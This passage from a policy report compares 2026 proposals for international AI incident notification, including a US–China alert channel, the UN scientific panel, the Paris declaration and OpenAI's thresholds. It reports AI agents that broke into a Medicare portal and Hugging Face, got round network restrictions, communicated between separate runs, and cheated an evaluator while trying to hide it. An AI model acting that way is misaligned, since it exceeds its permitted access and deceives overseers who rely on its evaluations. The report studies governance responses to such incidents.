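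A duty to share might reduce what the institutes learn. A company that voluntarily shows an unreleased model to Britain's institute may be less willing to do so if the details of any failure must reach Beijing two days later. Countries could reduce this risk by requiring companies to report serious incidents, so that the information no longer depended on goodwill. The agreement could also limit the first message to what other governments need to protect themselves, such as the kind of system attacked and the agent's methods, and leave out how the company trained the model.

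This problem is most acute with China, but a network without China would cover only part of frontier AI. The members could start with a narrow category of incident that every government would want to hear about, such as an AI agent that is still moving between other people's computers, and leave the rest for later.

### What the Athens Roundtable proposed

The meeting that The Future Society summarised was part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law that met in London that year. The closed session on incidents included 36 experts from 12 countries, among them people from the OECD, UNESCO, safety institutes and frontier AI companies. The Future Society published ideas that drew notable support, but the participants did not formally agree on them.

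The participants paid more attention than most reformers to what happens after a report arrives. Many organisations have never tested their response plans, whereas nuclear plants and airlines routinely rehearse emergencies. The summary therefore recommends that developers show they can handle an incident before they release a high-risk system. Governments would define emergency powers in advance, with clear conditions for using them and a named leader. Regulators would run exercises with the companies and agencies involved.

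The Medicare case supports this advice. A test warning to Services Australia would probably have revealed that the agency's security inbox went unread for more than a day. An international exercise could show whether an institute in Tokyo knows whom to call in Nairobi at the weekend. Such exercises are cheap, and governments could begin them before agreeing on any treaty.

The summary recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. GovAI would require reports of near misses too. The experts in London recognised that voluntary systems tend to miss serious harm, while compulsory ones can produce poor reports that companies write only to comply. A voluntary channel for near misses would therefore need to offer companies something in return. One suggestion was to protect companies from competition law so that they could discuss failures with one another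 without fear of prosecution for collusion.

Another suggestion was a trusted go-between that collects sensitive reports from companies and governments and shares them in anonymous or combined form. The cybersecurity industry already has such organisations, called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. The summary also proposes records of how companies use unreleased models internally, which regulators could see in confidence. Such records would have covered the experimental model behind the Medicare agent.

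The summary proposes that the Network help standards bodies develop reporting standards that work across countries. The Network would also agree on common protocols for sharing information, while each institute keeps its independence. International organisations would provide secure channels for incidents that affect several countries. Some participants doubted that one global standard was achievable, since countries differ in their risk tolerance, capacity and alliances. The summary therefore recommends systems that can exchange data without requiring countries to have identical rules.

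This would add some of the detail missing from the rapid response proposal, which sets a deadline but no format. The Athens ideas, however, set no deadline and do not require governments to share information with each other.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325 of August 2025. The Panel assesses the science, and governments meet at the Dialogue to discuss AI policy. The resolution limits both to non-military matters.

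The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Unlike the Network, the Panel includes experts from both China and the United States, with two from each. The Panel writes annual reports and shorter "thematic briefs", which should be useful for policy without recommending particular policies. The UN does not review or approve its findings.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News story, quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI. GDN Online reported that the meeting was not meant to produce a treaty.

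The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had published its Preliminary Report a few days earlier, and its first full report is due in 2027. The Preliminary Report treats incident reporting as one way to track how AI systems behave after release. It mentions the EU's reporting rules and the incident databases of the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and says that larger databases would match safety practice in other high-risk industries. It also warns that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to give them. The Panel describes the Network and similar forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and suggests that the UN could host a permanent dialogue between developers, governments and scientists.

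The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 21 September 2026, deals with one incident, the Hugging Face breach. It covers a longer period than the break-in itself, from May to July, when agents in OpenAI's training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have been separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The summary in the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists its evidence: disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. The Panel reviewed approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but made no recommendations.

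The Panel also found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The timing of its own brief illustrates this. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal had reached Services Australia 11 days before the brief came out, but the prime minister did not disclose the breach until three days after. The intrusion fell within the months that the Panel was studying and involved the same company's agents.

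Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model, and that the Panel is not transparent enough. They also ask why it chose this incident over others. The criticism of the framing is partly fair. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel does call neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but it regards agents that adopt their own goals as the graver concern. The question about selection would matter more if the Panel started receiving confidential reports, because outsiders could not see which cases it had passed over.

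### Assessing evidence and receiving alerts

A scientific panel and an alert office need different staff, powers and working practices. The WHO's alert staff check news and warning systems every day and can ask a government to verify a rumour within 24 hours. The Panel has time to compare evidence and record disagreement, but an office that had to warn hospitals the same day could not safely take that long.

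| | Alert office | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Early and incomplete reports of one event | Research, company disclosures and finished investigations |
| Timing | Hours, at any time of day | Annual reports, with briefs in between |
| Main decision | Whom to warn now | What the evidence supports |
| Typical mistake | A false alarm or a missed warning | A finding that later evidence overturns |
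| Product | A notice that someone can act on | An assessment that governments can share |

The Panel could still do useful work with incident reports weeks or months after the event. It has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, so governments could ask it to study anonymised reports from national regulators.

An office that pooled incident reports from several countries would usually recognise a shared cause much sooner than a single country would, provided the reports contained enough detail to match them. Suppose one fault causes an average of one incident a month, spread evenly and at random across ten countries. In a given month, a single country has about a 0.5% chance of seeing two or more of these incidents, while an office with reports from all ten has about a 26% chance.

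Anonymity makes it harder to link related reports. Only a few companies build frontier models, so readers could identify the developer from a report about an unreleased agent in a health statistics portal, even if it didn't name the company. If officials remove enough detail to prevent this, they may also remove what connects the incident to others. The Panel could then count an event twice if two countries reported it. A sensible compromise would be for a small secure office to hold the full reports, match them, and give the Panel a version with code numbers in place of company names.

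The Panel could also advise on severity. Before any emergency, it could publish a scale with worked examples, so that officials in different countries would rate the theft of model weights or the escape of an agent in roughly the same way. During an incident, governments could consult a few of its members at short notice, much as the WHO's Director-General consults an Emergency Committee. The Panel's mandate seems to allow a scientific opinion that an incident was severe, but advice to shut down a model would be harder to reconcile with the rule against prescribing policy.

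The exclusion of military matters would limit both tasks. Officials often don't know in the first hours whether an intrusion comes from a company's test, a criminal or a foreign army. The Panel might receive a case as a civilian incident and have to remove it from its files when investigators found a military connection. Governments would need to decide beforehand who takes over such cases.

### The Secretary-General's call for a framework

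On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados co-hosted in Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica lists the proposed elements as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying these measures.

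The list has no separate item for incident notification, but Guterres said that greater transparency about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His statement is broader than most reporting laws because it includes near misses, but it describes a benefit rather than proposing a rule. Neither account of the summit reports a deadline for notices, a contact point or a body that would receive them.

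The host asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and she agreed that it should. She also wanted her government to buy a company's models only if it could cut them off in an emergency. That power would be of little use against an agent like the one in the Medicare portal, which the Australian government had never bought and did not know was there, so a small state would first need a warning.

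The next day, Guterres told the UN Security Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted governments to use both to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks, but he did not ask either body to receive alerts.

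A year is short for a framework this broad, but the nuclear convention shows that governments can agree on notification alone in a few months when they want to. Governments could ask the Panel to draft the severity scale and the Network to write the technical part of a reporting form while diplomats negotiated the duty. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, 11 months before the one-year deadline he asked for, so he will not be in office to press them to meet it.

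## What did governments and companies put forward in 2026?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they have published no rules for using it. In the same week, leaders of 20 other countries called for shared reporting of serious incidents, and OpenAI proposed common reporting thresholds. In November, nine governments signed a declaration in Paris that supports rapid alerts in general terms. None of these initiatives yet requires one government to notify another or designates anyone to warn the public.

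| Initiative | Binding? | Who would receive notices | What would become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel, September | A political agreement, with no published text that creates a legal duty | The other government, at an office not yet named | Nothing specified |
| Leaders' call, 21 September | No | Not specified | Not specified |
| OpenAI's proposals, 21 and 23 September | Only if governments write them into law | No single recipient | Nothing specified |
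| Paris declaration, 9 November | No | Governments and companies, through arrangements they have yet to work out | Non-sensitive results of model tests, but not incident reports |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided, though disclosure of incidents is one of its themes |

### The US–China channel

On 20 September, after talks in New York with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, Associated Press, 2026). Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues. Bessent presented the mechanism as a way to communicate, not as a treaty (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*,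 2026). The United States kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, which made it harder for China to ask for chips in return.

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement. A few hours later, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which describe the channel in nearly the same terms apart from the name for AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers the channel in one sentence.

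Bessent's later remarks make progress on the channel hard to judge. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported on 3 October that Bessent planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree, although both governments had announced the channel a week earlier. He may have meant the procedure for using it. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on 10 November he described a direct alert channel for serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing models as part of the coming talks in Shenzhen.

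Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China called for AI to remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working.

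### Agencies, triggers and deadlines

When the proposal became public, TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which agencies would run the system or which incidents would trigger it. Both questions still seem open, and so is the deadline.

The US Treasury has led the talks, but a different office tests American companies' models and hears from their engineers. If the Treasury also became the contact point, its staff would have to find someone to explain a technical notice from Beijing before acting on it. Services Australia lost a day and a half because OpenAI's email went to the wrong inbox. A similar delay would be riskier for two governments that suspect each other of espionage.

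Each description has set a different trigger for notification. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of serious ones. The agreed sentence covers "AI incidents" without qualification. It would include an intrusion like the one in the Medicare portal, but the September wording might not, since the agent took statistics and credentials from a health website.

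The US and Chinese governments also need to decide who should notify whom, as one case shows. Bessent told the news site Axios, in an interview reported by Brown, that Kimi, a Chinese AI model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Because Anthropic, an American company, received the data, it was in a position to notice. If each government had to report only on its own companies' systems, China would have had to give notice, and it might not have known about the incident. The health rules address this problem by asking states to report evidence of risks outside their territory, and a US–China agreement could include a similar rule.

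Neither announcement mentions other countries. If an American AI agent entered servers in both China and Australia, the United States could warn China through the channel while Australia received no warning. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the Associated Press that the mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow, although they would need more detail about it to do so.

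### A design from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has worked out how such a channel could operate. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with four functions:

1. It would develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. Officials would routinely exchange information on risks, incidents and domestic rules.
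3. It would set up procedures for notifying incidents.
4. The two sides would consult after an incident and review what happened.

The first function would have to come early because officials can't apply a trigger that the two countries define differently. The fourth would give them a chance to correct a mistaken notice or ask why one never came.

Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese armed forces have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from such precedents that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, some of them working on military matters.

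*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* deals with the notices themselves. Elmgren and a colleague, Clarissa Koh, wrote it after Trump's visit to Beijing in May as a preview of a longer study. They want civilian agencies to host the channel because military contacts are more likely to break down when relations worsen. On the American side, the State Department could lead, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute. The State Department already runs a centre that exchanges notices on nuclear risks, and CAISI has agreements to test the leading developers' models before release.

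China's foreign ministry could be the State Department's counterpart. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, would supply the expertise. Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the regulator lead, since it has both technical staff and close ties to the political leadership. If it led, a notice could reach an engineer without first going to a minister.

The notices would be voluntary and would contain only technical facts about the incident. Officials would not use the channel to accuse anyone, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy. They would send each other messages even when there was no incident, so that both sides stayed in practice.

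A three-tier framework would govern when officials use the channel and how it operates in each case. It draws on a distinction made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. A sensible version might put a newly discovered weakness in the lowest tier and an agent still spreading through hospitals in the highest. Elmgren and Koh's preview doesn't set the boundaries between tiers, which would determine how often anyone used the channel.

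Their narrow definition of an incident covers a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Criminals stealing model weights could qualify, as could an AI system attacking power grids in several countries. The Medicare breach almost certainly would not qualify, and neither would most near misses. Routine exchanges might still cover these, but only if someone chose to mention them.

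### Hotline calls that nobody answered

The case for a separate AI channel rests partly on the failure of older ones. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, when American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, and in 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. They add that China left a separate defence telephone link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022 and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Setting up a call on that link also requires 48 hours' notice, twice as long as the health rules give a state to notify the WHO.

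These cases are good evidence that equipment alone doesn't make a government talk, but weaker evidence that a civilian channel would do better. In 1999 and 2001 Chinese leaders blamed the United States for Chinese deaths, and they might have ignored a civilian caller too. Elmgren and Koh admit that no channel between the two countries is immune to political shocks. After Pelosi's visit, China even cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement that IAPS uses as a model, and did not resume them until 2024.

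IAPS would lower this risk by handling clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. That works when officials can tell whether an act is hostile. In the first hours of an intrusion they may not be able to, and a government that suspects an attack is the most likely to stop answering. The routine exchanges matter most here, because an official in Beijing who has spoken to the same American engineer every month has some basis for believing that engineer during an incident.

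A reported near miss in the spring of 2026 would be a hard case for any civilian notification channel. TechSpot reports that American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI-assisted intelligence report, relying on a chatbot's mistake, falsely suggested that it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. According to two sources, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report again.

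That incident began with an AI error, could have led to fighting and involved nobody outside the American government until the last moment. The State Department might not have known about it in time to warn anyone. American and Chinese security experts have separately called for a military hotline for accidental or unauthorised AI activity, but neither government has publicly endorsed the idea. In September the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to a list published by Xinhua, but the list doesn't connect the memorandum to AI. Godek and Elmgren's military subgroups, together with adapted defence channels, would fill this gap better than the civilian channel alone.

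### Should the channel be voluntary?

Elmgren and Koh want a channel with no enforceable commitments, mainly for political reasons. China has demanded concessions before joining earlier arrangements with the United States. It has less reason to demand them again if it believes it needs the channel as much as the Americans do, and Elmgren and Koh see signs that it might. China's 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has singled out technological loss of control as a concern. Elmgren and Koh also think Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos model only to a limited group helped change the US administration's view of the risks.

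A voluntary channel also takes few resources and can start before either country has good domestic reporting. IAPS accepts that both countries' systems for collecting incident reports are underdeveloped, but argues that waiting for them to mature could take too long. The two countries would still have to overcome considerable mistrust. Lim and Kok (2026) discuss one source of it, American accusations that Chinese companies steal AI technology, in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

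On the other hand, a binding agreement between rivals need not be slow, as the 1971 accord between the United States and the Soviet Union showed. Negotiators would also have to decide which incidents require notice and how soon, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a government had broken the duty. A voluntary channel can open without those decisions, and they may never be made. A legal duty also helps an official who wants to send a notice when colleagues would prefer to wait.

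The earlier formula, *C* − *B* < *p*(*C* + *R*), helps show where a voluntary channel is likely to work. Suppose notifying does a government 100 units of harm (*C* = 100) and brings no help (*B* = 0). If the government would face no extra penalty when others discover an incident it hid (*R* = 0), it never gains from notifying, and breaks even only when discovery is certain. But if the other side might mistake the incident for an attack and retaliate, *R* could be 400, and notifying becomes the better choice once the chance of discovery exceeds 20%.

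Fear of retaliation can therefore partly replace a legal penalty between two nuclear powers. It gives each government a reason to report an AI agent loose in the other's networks, but not to report a near miss inside a company's laboratory, which the other side would probably never discover and could hardly mistake for an attack. A voluntary channel will be least effective for these near misses, although engineers in both countries could learn from them.

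A binding duty to share whatever each government knows could also require more disclosure from China than from the United States. China already requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents. No US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report an agent's escape, and Bessent told Axios that even the government's reviews of new models are voluntary. American officials could therefore comply honestly while reporting very little. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for an American reporting law first.

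One compromise would be to require notice of a short list of incidents, such as an agent still active in the other country's systems or the theft of dangerous model weights, and keep other notices voluntary. IAPS wants the channel to allow for deeper coordination later, so the two governments could add such a list after a year or two of routine use. Starting with the list would be better, but only if negotiating it didn't delay the channel's first use.

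### The leaders' call for shared reporting

On 21 September, two days before Xi's visit began, the presidents of Finland and several other countries joined prime ministers and foreign ministers in a short public appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories are the president of the European Commission and leaders from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan are not on the list, which remained open for others to join.

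The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capability levels.

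"Shared reporting" could mean that governments notify one another within a day, or that they publish similar statistics once a year. The appeal doesn't define a serious safety incident or name a recipient for reports. The proposed institution wouldn't necessarily help, because it would meet when a model reached a capability threshold, whether or not an incident had occurred. The model behind the Medicare breach might have passed such a threshold months before its agent broke into anything, or never have passed one.

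Anthony Albanese was among the signatories. His office had heard about the Medicare breach on 19 September, two days before the appeal appeared, and he told the public three days after it appeared. He may have agreed to sign before his office knew. Australia therefore supported shared reporting in principle while it had an undisclosed incident that other governments would have wanted to know about. It had no agreed place to send a notice, and the appeal did not provide one.

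### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, French president Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. The resulting declaration is known as both the Paris Call and the Paris Declaration, and published lists of its signatories differ. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), dated 10 November, lists nine countries (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published that evening, omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI.

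On either count, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If Bessent, who took part in the discussions, had signed, the declaration would have covered the home government of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The last of the declaration's three commitments covers information sharing, reporting and early warning. It describes rapid alert systems as essential. It is broader than many reporting laws because it includes serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and other "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include near misses. The information could pass between companies and governments, between governments, or between companies.

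The declaration's wording is much weaker where governments would have to act. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for sharing information, and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". A government could meet this commitment by holding one meeting and concluding that no mechanism would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth, and that criticism seems fair on incident notification.

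The declaration is firmer on whistleblowing and shutdown. Policymakers commit to offering confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This would make it a little more likely that someone reveals an incident a company has kept quiet. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That commitment covers the experimental model in the Medicare case, although a shutdown mechanism helps only once someone notices a reason to use it.

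The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of model evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. They give the Network a role in making test results comparable, but assign no one to receive incident reports.

### Britain's planned Manchester Compact

Britain wants to take the subject to the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office published the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). A week earlier, the UN secretary-general had asked governments for a global framework within a year.

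The plan's main advantage is its forum, the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Neither country joined the Paris declaration or is on the Finnish list. But G20 leaders decide by consensus and normally issue non-binding political statements. A compact that both countries can accept may therefore include less about incidents than the Paris text did.

The term "disclosure" also leaves much undecided. It covers both a company publishing a yearly account of its failures and a government telephoning another at night. Britain could clarify this by proposing a deadline and a contact point in its first draft, even if other members later removed them.

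*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), in Business Quarter, reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law. This order creates a further problem, because Britain would be asking other countries to disclose incidents before it had its own AI law requiring companies to report them. Companies give its AI Security Institute access to their models voluntarily, so the government might not have much to disclose. A short reporting law would put Britain in a stronger position to ask other countries for disclosure.

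### OpenAI's proposals

In February, Sam Altman called for a body like the IAEA. Addressing the UN Security Council on 23 September, he asked for something closer to the agency's work on accidents. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI事故誰通報？* ("Who reports AI incidents?"; Lin, 2026), he proposed common ways to measure what models can do, standards for grading incidents and reporting them quickly, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to share information about new weaknesses and threats.

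Altman argued that governments answerable to their people should take part in the major decisions on frontier AI, rather than leaving them to developers alone. But he named no institution to receive reports and proposed no deadline. A government that adopted his ideas would still have to decide who reports first and to whom.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had published a more specific policy paper on AI systems that help develop the next generation of AI. Under the proposal, developers would measure how much of that research AI carries out and decide in advance when a person must step in immediately. There would also be rules for classifying, tracking, reporting and responding to incidents, such as common severity levels and reporting thresholds.

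The paper recommends that the United States take the lead, working through safety institutes, industry groups and standards bodies. It lists relevant institutions in ten other countries, including Australia, India, Kenya and Britain. China is not among the ten, so the proposal would leave US dealings with a main rival in frontier AI to the bilateral channel.

Lin reports that OpenAI says the standards would not amount to a licence for AI models, a mandatory review before release or an approval system. Each government would decide whether to write any of the standards into law. Until one does, a company could ignore the thresholds without breaking any rule. Governments that want binding rules could still adopt the paper's technical definitions and add the obligation themselves.

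A company that will have to follow a reporting threshold has an interest in where it is set. A threshold that required confirmed injury, as several of California's triggers do, would spare OpenAI from reporting the Medicare or Hugging Face breach. Lin cites a Guardian report on the tension between Altman's appeal to democratic decisions and lobbying connected to OpenAI against stricter regulation. Lin also suggests practical tests of the initiative, including whether companies alone set the incident thresholds and whether independent experts get enough data.

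A fair answer to this objection is that OpenAI knows more than almost any regulator about how its agents fail. Thresholds written without that knowledge could miss important failures or overwhelm officials with trivial ones. The paper calls for independent technical experts and academics to take part, but leaves open how much power they would have. They would have much less influence if they could only comment on a company's draft than if they could change it.

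Governments could easily check any proposed threshold for bias by applying it to past incidents. If the Medicare intrusion falls below it, OpenAI should have to explain why Australia didn't need to know. The same test would work for a rival company, which might want to set its threshold just above its own failures.

In a speech on 23 September, Altman asked the Security Council for rapid incident reporting. The next day, Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had taken weeks to report.

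## Which proposals specify a route from a confidential report to a public alert?

No AI proposal specifies the whole route from a confidential report to a public alert. Most end once one government or safety institute has notified another, and some end earlier. Only the *Tentative Draft*, the proposed treaty against superintelligence, names an official who could warn the public over a government's objection, and only when the warning may reduce the chance of human extinction. The health rules, European cybersecurity law and software security practices could supply most of the missing steps.

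### The proposals against the seven questions

The table below compares the health and nuclear regimes with nine AI proposals on seven questions. "Not specified" means the proposal names no actor or condition.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the framework with eight criteria, does not specify which institutions would be responsible for applying it. The planned US–China channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

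| Regime or proposal | 1. Trigger, and who owes notice | 2. Recipient and deadline | 3. Other sources | 4. Who verifies | 5. Which states hear | 6. Who warns the public | 7. Can the state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulations | Four diseases, or two yes answers out of four; the state where it happens | WHO, 24 hours after assessment | Yes, after asking the state | The state, at the WHO's request | All, once a condition holds or the state agrees | The Director-General in an emergency; the WHO for lesser events already public | No |
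| Nuclear convention | A release that could matter across a border; the state with jurisdiction | IAEA and states that may be affected, "forthwith" | Not specified | Not specified | All, for the first notice | Not specified | Not specified |
| Gomez and colleagues | Eight criteria; sender not specified | Governments or developers; deadline not specified | Links to intelligence bodies | Not specified | Those that could help or may share the weakness | Not specified | Not specified |
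| *Tentative Draft* | A training run above the limit; the government that finds it | The new agency; deadline not specified | Whistleblowers and governments' own intelligence | The agency, by inspection | All parties, if the agency finds a violation | The Director-General, to reduce extinction risk | No |
| Strategic Foresight Group | A listed serious incident; the company | Recipient not specified; about 72 hours | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
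| Just Security | Harm that crosses a border; the safety institutes | The other institutes, 24 to 48 hours | Not specified | Not specified | Those in the institutes' network | Not specified | Not specified |
| Elmgren and Koh | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response; notice is voluntary | The other government; deadline not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The United States and China | Not specified | Not specified |
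| US–China channel, as announced | "AI incidents"; sender not specified | The other government; deadline not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The United States and China | Not specified | Not specified |
| Leaders' call | "Serious safety incidents"; sender not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Paris declaration | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and warning signs; sender not specified | Not specified | Whistleblowers, through confidential channels | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
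| OpenAI | Common thresholds, not yet set; sender not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The table leaves out the certification plan by Trager and colleagues, the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, and the outlines of a framework convention, because none of them requires governments to notify one another.

Eight of the nine AI proposals don't say when the recipient of a notice should pass it on or warn the public, and four of those don't name a recipient. Just Security's proposal would oblige recipients to respond as far as their domestic powers allow, and it is the only one with a deadline for an authority in one country to tell an authority in another.

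The fourth column may help to explain the sixth, because an office that cannot check a notice has little basis for passing it on to other governments, and even less for telling the public. Under the health rules, the WHO can ask questions and offer experts before it publishes anything. Under most of the AI proposals, the office would have only one government's account of what one company told it.

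Political support for sharing has grown faster than detailed plans for it. By early November, 30 countries and the European Union had endorsed the leaders' call, up from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission in September, according to The Future Society. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses across borders. It would start with shared categories and secure reporting, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow but gave no timetable, so it's too early to include the pilot in the table.

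Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) introduces The Future Society's six-pillar plan. The summary describes how governments, multilateral bodies and frontier AI companies could work together to detect and respond to incidents. It doesn't mention hospitals or small firms that an AI agent might attack.

### Who could decide to warn the public?

The *Tentative Draft* would give the Director-General a strong power over a narrow range of events. It is still a useful precedent, because it shows that treaty drafters can answer the sixth and seventh questions in a sentence or two.

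Chatham House, a London research institute, suggests that the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies could start by writing protocols for cross-border AI incidents. It would not have to wait for a treaty, because an organisation can adopt its own procedures for crises that affect its mandate. The office could receive notices and publish warnings based on public information, but it could not oblige governments to send it anything.

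Chatham House would also let governments draft crisis plans in advance and defer the hard questions, including limits on sovereignty, until they approve the plans and bring them into force. That is sensible for most of a plan, but not for deciding whether a government can block a public warning. This is also a question of sovereignty, and if governments negotiate it during an emergency, one of them will have a reason to conceal the incident.

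European law already provides a route from confidential report to public alert for cyber incidents. Under the NIS2 directive of 2022, operators in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. If the incident affects several member states, the authority that receives the notice informs the others. Article 23 lets the authority tell the public, or order the operator to do so, when this would help to prevent or deal with an incident or is otherwise in the public interest. The authority must consult the operator first but doesn't need its consent. Authorities in other affected member states may also inform the public where appropriate.

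NIS2 comes close to specifying a complete route, with a named decision-maker and criteria. But it doesn't cover AI developers as such, and Gomez and colleagues point out that it coordinates responses only within the EU.

### How an alert can do harm

A public alert may reveal a weakness that attackers can use, and there is some evidence of this with ordinary software. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks rose sharply when a software maker released a patch for a previously unknown flaw, then gradually declined. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, and many users are slow to install it.

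In an AI incident, the useful detail may be a method, such as a prompt that bypassed a model's safeguards. The same method may work on several companies' models, and those companies may need weeks of retraining to block it. If a model's weights are stolen, merely naming the model could help the thief find buyers.

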